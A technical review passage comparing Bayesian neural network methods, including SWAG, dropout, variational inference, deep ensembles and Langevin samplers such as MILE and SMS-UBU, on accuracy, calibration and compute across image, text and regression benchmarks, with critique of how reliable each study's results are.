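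To compare SWAG and the other methods on a common scale, Ashukha and colleagues ask how many independently trained networks would give the same calibrated log-likelihood (CLL). For a method $m$ with $k$ samples, the deep ensemble equivalent is

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k)=\min\{\,l\ge1:\ \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l)\ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\},$$

with straight-line interpolation between whole numbers of networks. They trained 128 networks for each of four architectures on both CIFAR datasets and 50 networks on ImageNet. For the other methods they mostly reused published settings and did not search for the best ones. The table gives results for VGG16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 100 samples per method. The last column follows from their results for ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 100 networks. Snapshot ensembles come from one long training run that repeatedly raises and lowers the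 learning rate and saves a network at the end of each cycle.

| Method | Error | NLL after scaling | Equivalent ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 5.83% | 0.223 | about 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.79% | 0.223 | about 1 |
| Laplace approximation | 5.80% | 0.200 | between 1 and 5 |
| Mean-field VI | 5.46% | 0.175 | between 1 and 5 |
| SWAG | 5.25% | 0.160 | almost 5 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 4.84% | 0.147 | just over 10 |
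| Snapshot ensemble | 4.54% | 0.137 | between 10 and 100 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.39% | 0.134 | 100 |

Averaging a hundred dropout passes performed about as well as a single network, and averaging a hundred SWAG samples performed no better than an ensemble of fewer than five independently trained networks. Methods that sample from several minima of the loss did much better. The Laplace approximation matched the single network's accuracy but had a better negative log-likelihood, even when each used its optimal temperature. Temperature scaling already corrects overall confidence, so the remaining advantage must have another source, such as better separation of easy images from hard ones.

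Ashukha and colleagues modified textbook VI heavily. They initialized it from a trained network and, on CIFAR, multiplied most of the KL penalty by $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, which amounts to a very cold posterior. Their results therefore measure how VI performs after the usual adjustments, not how well the mean-field posterior itself predicts.

On the CIFAR datasets, methods that save many networks from one training run matched deep ensembles with two to five times fewer epochs. But they needed more networks, so each prediction took up to 25 times as much computation.

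In the same study, Ashukha and colleagues gave each ensemble member a different random crop of the test image, a technique called test-time augmentation. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of deep ensembles but lowered their log-likelihood, because the extreme crops miscalibrated predictions whose temperature had been nearly optimal. After temperature scaling, which adjusts a single parameter, the ensembles with random crops beat the plain ones. Milder crops avoided the problem.

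### One larger network or several smaller ones

The computation needed to train an ensemble of five networks could instead train one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued for this alternative in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They found that performance on ordinary data predicted performance on shifted data in about the same way for ensembles and single networks, so ensembles showed no special robustness. A larger single network could also reproduce an ensemble's gains in accuracy and uncertainty estimation.

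The CIFAR-10 results of Ashukha and colleagues provide a partial check on ordinary data, with temperature scaling applied to all models. WideResNet, their largest network, has several times as many weights as five ResNet-110s combined.

| Model | Error | NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 VGG16 networks | 4.39% | 0.134 |
| 5 ResNet-110 networks | 3.77% | 0.117 |
| 10 ResNet-110 networks | 3.63% | 0.112 |
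| 1 WideResNet | 3.70% | 0.124 |
| 5 WideResNets | 3.11% | 0.097 |

One WideResNet beat an ensemble of a hundred VGG16 networks on both measures, so a better architecture can help more than averaging many networks. It was about as accurate as an ensemble of five to ten ResNet-110s, which supports Abe and colleagues. Its NLL was slightly worse, so the ResNet-110 ensemble may have had somewhat better probabilities at equal accuracy, although the gap to the five-member ensemble is about as small as the variation between runs. An ensemble of WideResNets also did better than a single one. A large network is therefore the better choice for a user who can train only one, but a user who already has the largest network that suits the data can still gain from training several copies.

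### Samplers compared without an ensemble

*URSABench* (Vadera, Li and colleagues, 2022), a suite of models, tasks and tuning tools, is the widest test of stochastic-gradient samplers. It covers a small network on MNIST, both ResNet-50 and WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It compares SGLD, SGHMC, their cyclical versions, SWAG-diagonal, subspace inference, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary network, and includes HMC on MNIST only. It does not include deep ensembles or mean-field VI, so its results can't be used to compare the samplers with either.

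Vadera and colleagues tuned each method on MNIST with up to 200 automatic trials. On CIFAR they used settings from the literature or searched near them, and on the larger networks they started every method from a trained network. Their summary scores leave out ECE, which appears only in the detailed results. For each experiment, the table compares the most accurate method with the one that had the lowest ECE. The number after each cyclical sampler's name is the number of samples.

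| Data and network | Most accurate | Accuracy | ECE | Lowest ECE | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | SGHMC | 98.6% | 0.007 | Ordinary network | 98.6% | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Cyclical SGHMC, 50 | 96.2% | 0.009 | Cyclical SGHMC, 50 | 96.2% | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Cyclical SGLD, 50 | 96.7% | 0.009 | Cyclical SGHMC, 50 | 96.2% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Cyclical SGHMC, 9 | 79.4% | 0.048 | Subspace inference | 76.1% | 0.032 |
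| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Cyclical SGLD, 50 | 82.7% | 0.030 | Cyclical SGHMC, 50 | 81.3% | 0.024 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Cyclical SGHMC, 6 | 77.1% | 0.029 | Monte Carlo dropout | 76.0% | 0.026 |

The most accurate method and the method with the lowest ECE differ in five of the six experiments, but most of the differences in ECE are tiny, and some of these methods tied with others for first place. The clearest case is ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where subspace inference was better calibrated than cyclical SGHMC but more than three percentage points less accurate, with a worse NLL (0.920 against 0.794).

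Vadera and colleagues also tested how well the predictions support decisions. In the CIFAR-100 version of the test, missing a tank, rocket or pick-up truck counts ten times as much as any other error. The total cost for ResNet-50 was 224 for cyclical SGHMC, 233 for dropout and 261 for subspace inference. Dropout had a lower cost than subspace inference because it was more accurate, even though its ECE of 0.115 was more than three times as high.

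The effect of dropout depended on the network. On CIFAR-100, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.2% to 78.6% and lowered its ECE from 0.148 to 0.115, but it lowered the WideResNet's accuracy from 80.6% to 79.8% and raised its ECE from 0.046 to 0.081. Vadera and colleagues fine-tuned the dropout networks after ordinary training, which doubled the training time, so some of ResNet-50's gain may come from the extra epochs.

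SWAG's results show how much a method's rank can depend on its implementation. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, Ashukha and colleagues found that ten SWAG samples cut the error from 3.7% to 3.3%. Vadera and colleagues found that SWAG raised the error from 3.7% to 8.1%. They used SWAG-diagonal, which ignores correlations between weights, but this alone seems unlikely to explain such a large increase.

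### Shifts that occur in practice

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the shift comes from the application itself rather than from artificial changes such as rotation or fog. In iWildCam, models identify animals in photographs from camera traps at locations not seen in training. In FMoW, the test satellite images are from later years than the training images, and models are scored on the world region where they do worst. In RxRx1, models identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell image shows, with test images from new experimental batches. The other three datasets are two text tasks and a regression task.

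They kept the published training settings for these datasets and the standard settings for each method. If a method did unexpectedly badly, they searched for better settings on validation data. In five of the six tasks, they fine-tuned a pretrained network. For VI in these tasks, they made only the final classification layers Bayesian, which limits the compute to between 1.6 and 3.7 times that of ordinary fine-tuning.

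Besides ECE, they report a signed version, which drops the absolute value:

$$\mathrm{sECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr).$$

The bins cancel out of this sum, so it equals accuracy minus mean confidence, which is negative for an overconfident model and positive for an underconfident one. The table gives accuracy and unsigned ECE on the shifted image data. All the models in the table were overconfident. Each ensemble of dropout, SWAG or VI models consists of five separately fine-tuned copies, each with its own posterior samples.

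| Method | iWildCam accuracy | ECE | FMoW accuracy | ECE | RxRx1 accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 0.140 | 31.0% | 0.526 | 8.3% | 0.262 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.0% | 0.138 | 30.7% | 0.520 | 8.3% | 0.288 |
| SWAG | 73.3% | 0.117 | 30.8% | 0.501 | 8.6% | 0.301 |
| Last-layer VI | 71.8% | 0.097 | 30.6% | 0.448 | 3.8% | 0.045 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2% | 0.019 | 34.2% | 0.271 | 12.2% | 0.071 |
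| Ensemble of dropout models | 76.3% | 0.014 | 35.3% | 0.253 | 12.1% | 0.081 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 76.2% | 0.033 | 33.8% | 0.270 | 12.6% | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of last-layer VI models | 74.8% | 0.015 | 33.9% | 0.233 | not reported | not reported |

Ensembling greatly improved both accuracy and calibration, more than any single-valley method did. Adding dropout, SWAG or VI to the ensemble members made little further difference. Rankings by accuracy and by calibration sometimes differed. On RxRx1, the SWAG ensemble was the most accurate but had a higher ECE than the plain deep ensemble. On FMoW, an ensemble of Laplace approximations had by far the lowest ECE, 0.123, but its accuracy of 30.1% was below that of a single ordinary network.

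On iWildCam, each single network was about ten percentage points more accurate on familiar camera locations than on new ones, but the deep ensemble's accuracy was 75.2% on both, and most of the other ensembles also scored nearly the same on both. Seligmann and colleagues describe the ensembles as less accurate on familiar data, but it is more likely that the ensembles' table rows for familiar locations repeat the results for new ones.

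On RxRx1, Seligmann and colleagues also found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration when they changed the settings of last-layer VI. As they narrowed the prior standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1, accuracy fell from 3.8% to 3.5% to 3.1%, while ECE fell from 0.045 to 0.015 to 0.008. Reducing the weight on the KL penalty from 1 to 0.2 raised accuracy to 4.6% and ECE to 0.117. iVON, a form of VI with a different optimiser, was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.009, even though it had learned almost nothing and its accuracy was only 0.3%.

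On the regression task, predicting the wealth of African villages and towns from satellite images, the methods were too close to rank by accuracy. The correlation between prediction and truth was 0.49 for a single network and 0.52 for the deep ensemble, with confidence intervals of about plus or minus 0.07. The methods differed more clearly in calibration, with an average gap between the stated and actual coverage of prediction intervals of 0.38 for a single network, 0.28 for the deep ensemble and 0.21 for rank-1 VI, which learns a small number of random rescalings of each layer instead of a Gaussian for every weight.

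### Fine-tuned language models

The ranking reversed on the two text tasks, CivilComments and Amazon, where the models start from DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model. In CivilComments, the model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the main score is its accuracy on the demographic group where it does worst. In Amazon, the model predicts the star rating of a product review by a reviewer who is not in the training data.

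| Method | Worst-group accuracy, CivilComments | ECE | Overall accuracy, CivilComments | ECE | Accuracy, Amazon | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 42.0% | 0.353 | 91.6% | 0.012 | 65.5% | 0.067 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9% | 0.349 | 91.6% | 0.010 | 65.9% | 0.058 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6% | 0.417 | 91.8% | 0.007 | 65.7% | 0.020 |
| SWAG | 44.8% | 0.197 | 87.7% | 0.152 | 63.9% | 0.032 |
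| Last-layer VI | 53.7% | 0.362 | 91.8% | 0.056 | 69.5% | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of last-layer VI models | 52.5% | 0.338 | 92.2% | 0.041 | 70.9% | 0.105 |

On the text tasks, the deep ensemble was no better than a single network. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that its members converge to the same region of the loss landscape because they all start from the same pretrained weights. Shared starting weights cannot be the whole explanation, since the image ensembles also had them and still worked. The text models used smaller learning rates, which may have kept the members closer together. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure could also be specific to that model.

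Last-layer VI was much more accurate than the other methods, but on Amazon its ECE was more than twice that of a single network. Weaker weight decay improved the ordinary network but did not close the gap, and restricting dropout or SWAG to the last layers did not reproduce the gain. The Gaussian approximation does not seem to be responsible either, because iVON uses the same kind of Gaussian and reached only 66.1% on Amazon. The gain may come more from how this version of VI trains the final layers than from how it represents uncertainty.

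On Amazon, VI had an ECE of 0.128 on reviews by familiar reviewers, all of it from overconfidence, and 0.154 on reviews by new reviewers. A temperature fitted on the familiar reviewers' reviews would therefore probably remove most of the calibration error on the new ones. The ensemble of VI models had the best NLL of any method, 0.748, even without temperature scaling.

SWAG was the best calibrated method only for the worst group in CivilComments, although Seligmann and colleagues conclude that it was the best calibrated on these tasks. It was less confident than the other methods on all comments. This lowered the ECE from 0.353 to 0.197 for the worst group, where the other models were badly overconfident. Over all comments, where the ordinary network was already calibrated, SWAG was severely underconfident and had an ECE of 0.152. On Amazon, dropout was more accurate than SWAG and had a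 lower ECE.

Results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 show the same effect. The table gives signed errors on clean images and at the strongest of five corruption levels.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Signed ECE | Accuracy, corrupted | Signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 92.5% | −0.045 | 68.9% | −0.217 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | +0.007 | 62.9% | −0.141 |
| Mean-field VI | 89.8% | −0.046 | 58.4% | −0.268 |
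| SWAG | 92.1% | +0.042 | 69.6% | −0.012 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | +0.003 | 73.3% | −0.075 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 94.0% | +0.099 | 72.8% | +0.082 |

Corruption pushed every method towards overconfidence. Dropout and the deep ensemble were almost perfectly calibrated on clean images and became overconfident, while SWAG went from underconfident to nearly calibrated. A method that is underconfident on clean data may therefore be the best calibrated on shifted data, but users would need to know the size of the shift in advance to choose it for that reason. The deep ensemble remained the most accurate of the six methods. Combining five SWAG models raised accuracy at both levels but more than doubled the ECE on clean images, because averaging made the predictions even more underconfident.

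The team also measured each method's distance from the HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues. On clean images, SWAG (total variation 0.130) and dropout (0.132) were closer to HMC than the deep ensemble (0.144), and ensembles of SWAG models were closer still (0.107). None of these rankings matches the ranking by accuracy. HMC did poorly on corrupted images, as in the earlier experiments.

### How large a difference must be

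Many of the gaps in these tables are small, and a second training run could reverse some of them. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, measured how far one run can mislead. They trained small networks on six regression datasets with between 10 and 2,000 training points, and repeated each experiment 50 times with new training samples and new random starts. Their score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

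$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\bigl(F(t)-\mathbf 1[t\ge y]\bigr)^2dt,$$

where $F(t)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $t$. Lower is better, and for a forecast that consists of a single number it equals the absolute error. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the 50 runs on Kin8nm, a dataset about the movement of a robot arm.

| Method | 100 training points | 500 | 2,000 |
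|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 0.83 ± 0.34 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.15 | 0.19 ± 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.19 ± 0.00 |
| Mean-field VI | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.00 |

Dropout and VI clearly beat the ensemble at 500 points, but the methods were nearly level at 2,000. At 500 points, only 14% of the single-network runs came within 10% of the average. Results became less reliable as the data increased to 500 points, and they were still least reliable at that size when Zhan and colleagues used only 20 or 30 of the repetitions.

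The paper attributes the instability to the loss for networks that predict their own noise level. In the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the gradient for the predicted mean $\mu$ is $-(y-\mu)/\sigma^2$. A network that fits a point badly can raise $\sigma$ instead of correcting $\mu$, which shrinks the gradient that would correct it. At $\sigma=3$ the gradient is a ninth of its value at $\sigma=1$. With a modified loss called β-NLL it is a third, and the variance on Kin8nm fell smoothly as the data grew. According to the main text, the dropout and VI networks do not learn a noise level this way, but the appendix describes the same two-output network for all methods, so the cause of their stability is less certain. No such peaks appeared on four classification datasets scored by Brier score.

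One of the paper's headline figures is doubtful. The paper reports a typical single-run error of 93.6% for one network on a bicycle-rental dataset with 100 training points, but the paper's mean and standard deviation, 0.95 and 0.48, imply about 51%.

The standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how many runs a comparison needs. If two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and their true means differ by $\Delta$, the difference between their averages over $k$ runs exceeds two standard errors when

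$$k\ge\frac{4\,(s_1^2+s_2^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

On Kin8nm with 100 points, separating dropout from the ensemble takes three runs of each, while separating the ensemble from VI takes about 72.

Image benchmarks are less noisy because the training set is large and fixed. In experiments by Ashukha and colleagues, the error of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet each varied by about 0.15 points from run to run, so a gap between two single runs means little unless it exceeds about 0.4 points. In *URSABench*, the 2.1-point lead of cyclical SGLD over an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably real. Its samplers differ by at most 0.3 points on ImageNet, and SGHMC leads the ordinary WideResNet by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, so these differences are not established.

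Reported confidence intervals can also be too narrow. For most of their fine-tuned ensembles, Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks and formed each ensemble by leaving one out. Any two of these five-member ensembles share four networks, so their results vary less than those of independently trained ensembles would. The gap between ensembles and single networks on the image tasks is far too large for this to matter, but the ranking of the ensembles is much less certain.

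## Comparisons run by the authors of a new method

Most evidence on the newest Bayesian methods comes from the researchers who propose them. They can test a method on networks of realistic size, often with millions of weights, long before an independent team adds it to a benchmark. But they choose the datasets, the scores and the settings of the rival methods, and they usually tune their own method most carefully. The methods also rarely get equal amounts of computation. The researchers' most credible results are therefore those that go against their interest, such as a rival method winning.

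### Variational methods: IVON and VIKING

Shen and colleagues introduced IVON (improved variational online Newton) in 2024 to make VI work for large networks. It fits a mean-field Gaussian, like ordinary VI, but gets the standard deviations from the optimiser instead of learning them separately. IVON is a second-order method, which means that it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. High curvature means that a small change in a weight raises the loss sharply, so the data determine that weight precisely. One curvature estimate $h_i$ can therefore set both the step size and the uncertainty:

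$$m_i\leftarrow m_i-\alpha\,\frac{g_i+\delta m_i}{h_i+\delta},\qquad \sigma_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h_i+\delta)}}.$$

Here $m_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of weight $i$, $g_i$ is a running average of its gradient, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\delta$ is the weight decay and $N$ is the number of training examples. With $N=50{,}000$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, a weight with no curvature has a standard deviation of 0.45, the same as under the prior. A curvature of 0.02 reduces the standard deviation to 0.03.

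Computing the curvature directly would take too long, so IVON estimates it from the gradient. It draws $w_i=m_i+\sigma_i\epsilon_i$, computes the gradient at that point, and multiplies it by $(w_i-m_i)/\sigma_i^2$. For a quadratic loss $\tfrac12a(w-c)^2$, whose curvature is $a$, the product is

$$\frac{a(m-c)\,\epsilon}{\sigma}+a\epsilon^2.$$

The first term averages to zero and the second to $a$. A single estimate is noisy, so IVON keeps a running average. Each step needs only one gradient, as in ordinary training.

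Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) proposed a sampler in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* and compared it with IVON, among other methods. They trained an 18-layer network (ResNet-18, 11.2 million weights) on CIFAR-10. Every method in the table except the ensemble explores a single solution.

| Method | Accuracy | LPPD |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 85.4% | −0.44 |
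| Laplace approximation | 89.2% | −0.45 |
| IVON | 87.4% | −1.62 |
| Cyclical SGLD, one chain | 88.4% | −0.36 |
| Deep ensemble of 8 | 90.0% | −0.30 |

IVON was two percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network but had a far worse log-likelihood. Its LPPD corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.20 for the true class, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary network. Extreme confidence in wrong answers or very low confidence in general could cause this, and temperature scaling might correct much of the problem in either case.

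Sommer and colleagues ran IVON with the default settings of its published code but searched step sizes across five to six orders of magnitude for each sampler, so their result is weak evidence about what a tuned IVON can do. In the independent benchmark by Seligmann and colleagues, IVON was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on product reviews but learned almost nothing on cell images, which also suggests that it needs careful tuning.

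VIKING, a variational method from 2025, gives up the assumption that weights are independent. It separates the directions in weight space that change the predictions on the training data from those that leave them unchanged, and gives each group its own spread. A calculation by Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, explains why the two groups need different treatment. Let $J$ hold the derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights, let $\Upsilon$ hold the precision of those outputs, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the prior. Near a trained solution, the posterior covariance is roughly

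$$\bigl(J^\top\Upsilon J+\tau^{-2}I\bigr)^{-1}.$$

If moving the weights along a direction $v$ changes no training output, then $Jv=0$ and the variance along $v$ is $\tau^2$, the same as under the prior. If the data determine the sum of two weights but not their difference, VIKING can have a small variance for the sum and a large one for the difference, which a mean-field Gaussian cannot.

In the VIKING paper's own evaluation, deep ensembles predicted best but were not the best calibrated. The ensembles' lead in prediction is credible because VIKING is a variational method, and its developers had no reason to favour ensembles.

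### Chains that start from trained networks

A sampler that starts from random weights can spend most of its time reaching a probable region. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Robnik and colleagues, 2025) introduces MILE, which avoids this by training a deep ensemble first and starting one chain from each member.

The sampler moves through weight space at constant speed, and only its direction changes. With $u$ for the direction, a vector of length one, and $d$ for the number of weights, the motion is

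$$dw=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^\top)\Bigl(\frac{\nabla\log p(w\mid\mathcal D)}{d-1}\,dt+\eta\,dW\Bigr).$$

The gradient turns the chain towards more probable weights. The noise $dW$, with strength $\eta$, turns it at random so that it reaches new regions, and the factor $I-uu^\top$ keeps its speed constant. Physicists call motion at fixed total energy "microcanonical". This sampler has the right long-run distribution for any $\eta$, including zero, whereas HMC must keep drawing fresh momenta to sample the right distribution.

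MILE has no accept step, because the step size that keeps the acceptance rate constant shrinks as the network grows. A finite step makes the energy drift, so the method measures the drift and adjusts the step size to keep it near a target. Each chain goes through three stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Run 50,000 warm-up steps to set the step size and $\eta$. The target for the energy drift starts high, which favours exploration, and then falls.
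3. Run 10,000 sampling steps and keep every tenth or every hundredth network.

Without these adjustments, between 78% and 86% of chains failed numerically on four small datasets, even when they started from trained networks; with them, none failed. Each step takes two gradients over the full training set, for a total of 120,000 per chain. The no-U-turn sampler, started from the same networks, needed about nine times as many.

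The table compares the three methods on six regression datasets. The networks are small, and the results are averages over three random splits of the data. The calibration error is the root mean squared gap between the stated and actual coverage of 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% intervals.

| Dataset | RMSE, ensemble | RMSE, no-U-turn | RMSE, MILE | Calibration error, ensemble | Calibration error, no-U-turn | Calibration error, MILE |
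|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.309 | 0.214 | 0.206 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Bike sharing | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.236 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Concrete | 0.304 | 0.273 | 0.250 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Energy | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Protein | 0.742 | 0.703 | 0.702 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Yacht | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.033 | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.133 |

MILE had the lowest RMSE on all six datasets but the lowest calibration error on only one. On the energy data, its calibration error was nearly twice that of the no-U-turn sampler, though the gap between the two samplers was small on most of the other datasets. The deep ensemble was clearly worse calibrated than MILE on the bike-sharing and energy data and about as well calibrated on the airfoil, concrete and protein data. The yacht test sets have only about 62 points, so chance alone moves the coverage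 of a 50% interval by about six percentage points.

MILE also had a better LPPD than the ensemble on all six. Its results on small classification problems were less consistent. On a set of 207 sonar readings, it classified 78% of the test cases correctly with an NLL of 0.98. Always giving each class a probability of one half would give an NLL of 0.69, so MILE must have been badly overconfident. A particle-based sampler was about as accurate, but its NLL was 0.54.

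### Sampling with small batches

MILE needs the full training set for every gradient, which rules out large datasets. Sommer and colleagues therefore asked whether the noise from small batches could replace the random turns in the equation above. They proved that it can if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Otherwise the chain converges to a distribution other than the posterior.

They measured the bias on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal widths, as the squared error in the average of each squared coordinate relative to the variance of that square. The bias was 0.003 with equal noise and 0.245 with unequal noise, worse than SGLD's 0.184. To correct this, they keep running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of each weight's gradient and use them to rescale the weights so that the noise is the same size for every weight. This cut the bias to 0.038. The correction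 treats each weight separately, so it can only partly correct noise that is correlated between weights.

The corrected sampler still diverged on a residual network with 428,000 weights. Sommer and colleagues added a safeguard that fits a distribution to recent energy errors and undoes any step whose error falls in the top 2%. The step size also shrinks after large errors and grows after small ones. Without the safeguard, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the level of guessing. Unlike the accept step of HMC, the safeguard does not make the sampler exact.

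They tested the final method, pSMILE, against other ensembles on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The Imagenette network was a vision transformer with 22 million weights. The CIFAR-10 ensembles had eight members or chains, and the Imagenette ensembles had four.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | LPPD | Brier score | Accuracy, Imagenette | LPPD | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
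| Deep ensemble | 90.0% | −0.303 | 0.155 | 76.9% | −0.986 | 0.337 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.4% | −0.258 | 0.126 | 76.4% | −0.782 | 0.333 |
| SGHMC | 91.0% | −0.291 | 0.139 | 75.8% | −0.784 | 0.344 |
| pSMILE | 91.4% | −0.260 | 0.126 | 77.3% | −0.771 | 0.311 |

On CIFAR-10, pSMILE had a better LPPD than the deep ensemble (−0.26 against −0.30) and higher accuracy (0.91 against 0.90), but it only matched cyclical SGLD, an older method. The experiment is therefore better evidence for sampling from trained starting points than for the new sampler. On Imagenette, pSMILE and the ensemble both had an accuracy of about 0.77, but pSMILE had a better LPPD (−0.77 against −0.99). SGHMC also had a much better LPPD than the ensemble, but it was less accurate and had a slightly worse Brier score. A few very confident mistakes by the ensemble could explain this.

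pSMILE's lead in LPPD on Imagenette depends on the step size. The table shows each sampler at the setting with its best LPPD. Sommer and colleagues tried four step sizes, and pSMILE beat cyclical SGLD's LPPD of −0.782 at only one of them. pSMILE had better accuracy and a better Brier score than cyclical SGLD at three of the four. At the largest step size, pSMILE's accuracy fell to 70.2% and its LPPD to −1.06, both worse than the plain ensemble's.

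These results give little information about calibration. Sommer and colleagues did not compute an ECE. They judge calibration by a score called AURC, which they describe as the area under the reliability curve. The abbreviation usually stands for the area under the risk–coverage curve, which measures whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. Their values fit the usual meaning, since the failed run with 10% accuracy had an AURC of 0.88, close to its error rate of 90%.

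The deep ensemble was also a weak baseline. An ensemble of the smaller ResNet-20 reached 94.4% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark by Seligmann and colleagues. The ResNet-18 experiment used a different normalization layer from most image classifiers, to suit the samplers. Sampling took about 10% longer than the initial training, so the compute used for pSMILE could have trained 16 or 17 ensemble members instead of eight. At test time, pSMILE averaged 800 networks, compared with eight for the ensemble.

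### Reversing the order of the batches

*Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2025) presents SMS-UBU, which reduces the error from small batches by changing their order. The method divides the training set into random batches, takes one step with each, and then goes through the same batches in reverse. Much of the error that depends on the order cancels between the two passes, so the bias in the sampled distribution shrinks with the square of the step size. Halving the step cuts the bias to a quarter, compared with a half for ordinary small-batch sampling.

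The proof assumes that the loss surface is a single bowl, which is not true of a neural network. Paulin and colleagues therefore sample only the neighbourhood of one solution $w^*$, which they find by averaging the weights over the last epochs of training (stochastic weight averaging, or SWA). The chain samples from the density proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-U(w)-\frac{\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\Bigr),$$

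where $U$ is the negative log posterior and $\rho$ is 0.14 in most of the experiments. The extra term acts as a second prior centred on the trained network. A weight that the data do not constrain stays within a few tenths of its trained value, whereas under the usual prior, with a standard deviation of 1, it could range much further. This should limit the damage that idle weights did to HMC on corrupted images. The price is that the chain no longer samples the true posterior, even in the limit of a long run.

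Paulin and colleagues tested ensembles of such chains on Fashion-MNIST, on photographs of people with blonde or brown hair, and on chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. They trained 64 networks independently for each dataset and grouped them into ensembles of various sizes. On all three datasets, the sampled ensembles were slightly more accurate and much better calibrated than ordinary ensembles of the same size. Paulin and colleagues measured calibration by NLL, the ranked probability score, and the adaptive calibration error (ACE), which resembles ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of predictions and covers every class.

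The X-ray network had about 870,000 weights. There were 5,217 training images and only 600 test images, so a difference of one percentage point in accuracy is six images. Paulin and colleagues expanded the training set to 47,400 images with random rotations, shifts, crops and brightness changes. They counted each altered image in full in the likelihood, so every original X-ray counted about nine times. If the altered versions carry little new information, this amounts to a cold likelihood, which could account for part of the calibration gain.

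Comparing ensembles of equal size also favoured the sampler. Each chain took 60 epochs, 40 of them for sampling, while an ordinary ensemble member took 15 and an SWA member took 20. With the same training compute, the ordinary ensemble could have had four times as many members and the SWA ensemble three times as many.

On CIFAR-10, Paulin and colleagues trained a much wider network with 73 million weights and compared single models, averaged over four runs.

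| Method | Accuracy | ACE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.015 | 0.548 |
| SWA | 89.4% | 0.014 | 0.562 |
| SMS-UBU | 89.8% | 0.005 | 0.309 |

Compared with SWA, SMS-UBU cut the calibration error by more than half and hardly changed accuracy. But SMS-UBU averages many networks, while each of the other two rows is a single network without temperature scaling, and the comparison includes no deep ensemble. Paulin and colleagues also point out that 89.79% accuracy after 90 epochs beats the 89.64% that Izmailov and colleagues reached with HMC after 60 million epochs. That gap is smaller than the variation between Paulin and colleagues' own runs (0.2 points), and the two studies used different networks and different numbers of training images.

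### Why a few short chains might be enough

MILE, pSMILE and SMS-UBU all rely on short chains near trained networks, which works only if the chains together represent the posterior well. Kobialka and colleagues argue that representing the posterior becomes easier as networks grow, because extra units connect regions that are separate in a small network.

Kobialka and colleagues' simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by $\beta=\sum_{m=1}^{M}a_mb_m$, where $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the weights into and out of hidden unit $m$. Suppose the data require $\beta=1$. With one unit, $a_1$ and $b_1$ must both be positive or both be negative, and a chain must pass through poor fits to get from one case to the other. With many units, one pair can change sign while the others make up the difference. They show that, for a fixed $\beta$, the covariance of $a_m$ and $b_m$ is $\beta/M$, so each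 pair looks more and more like a draw from the prior as the network widens.

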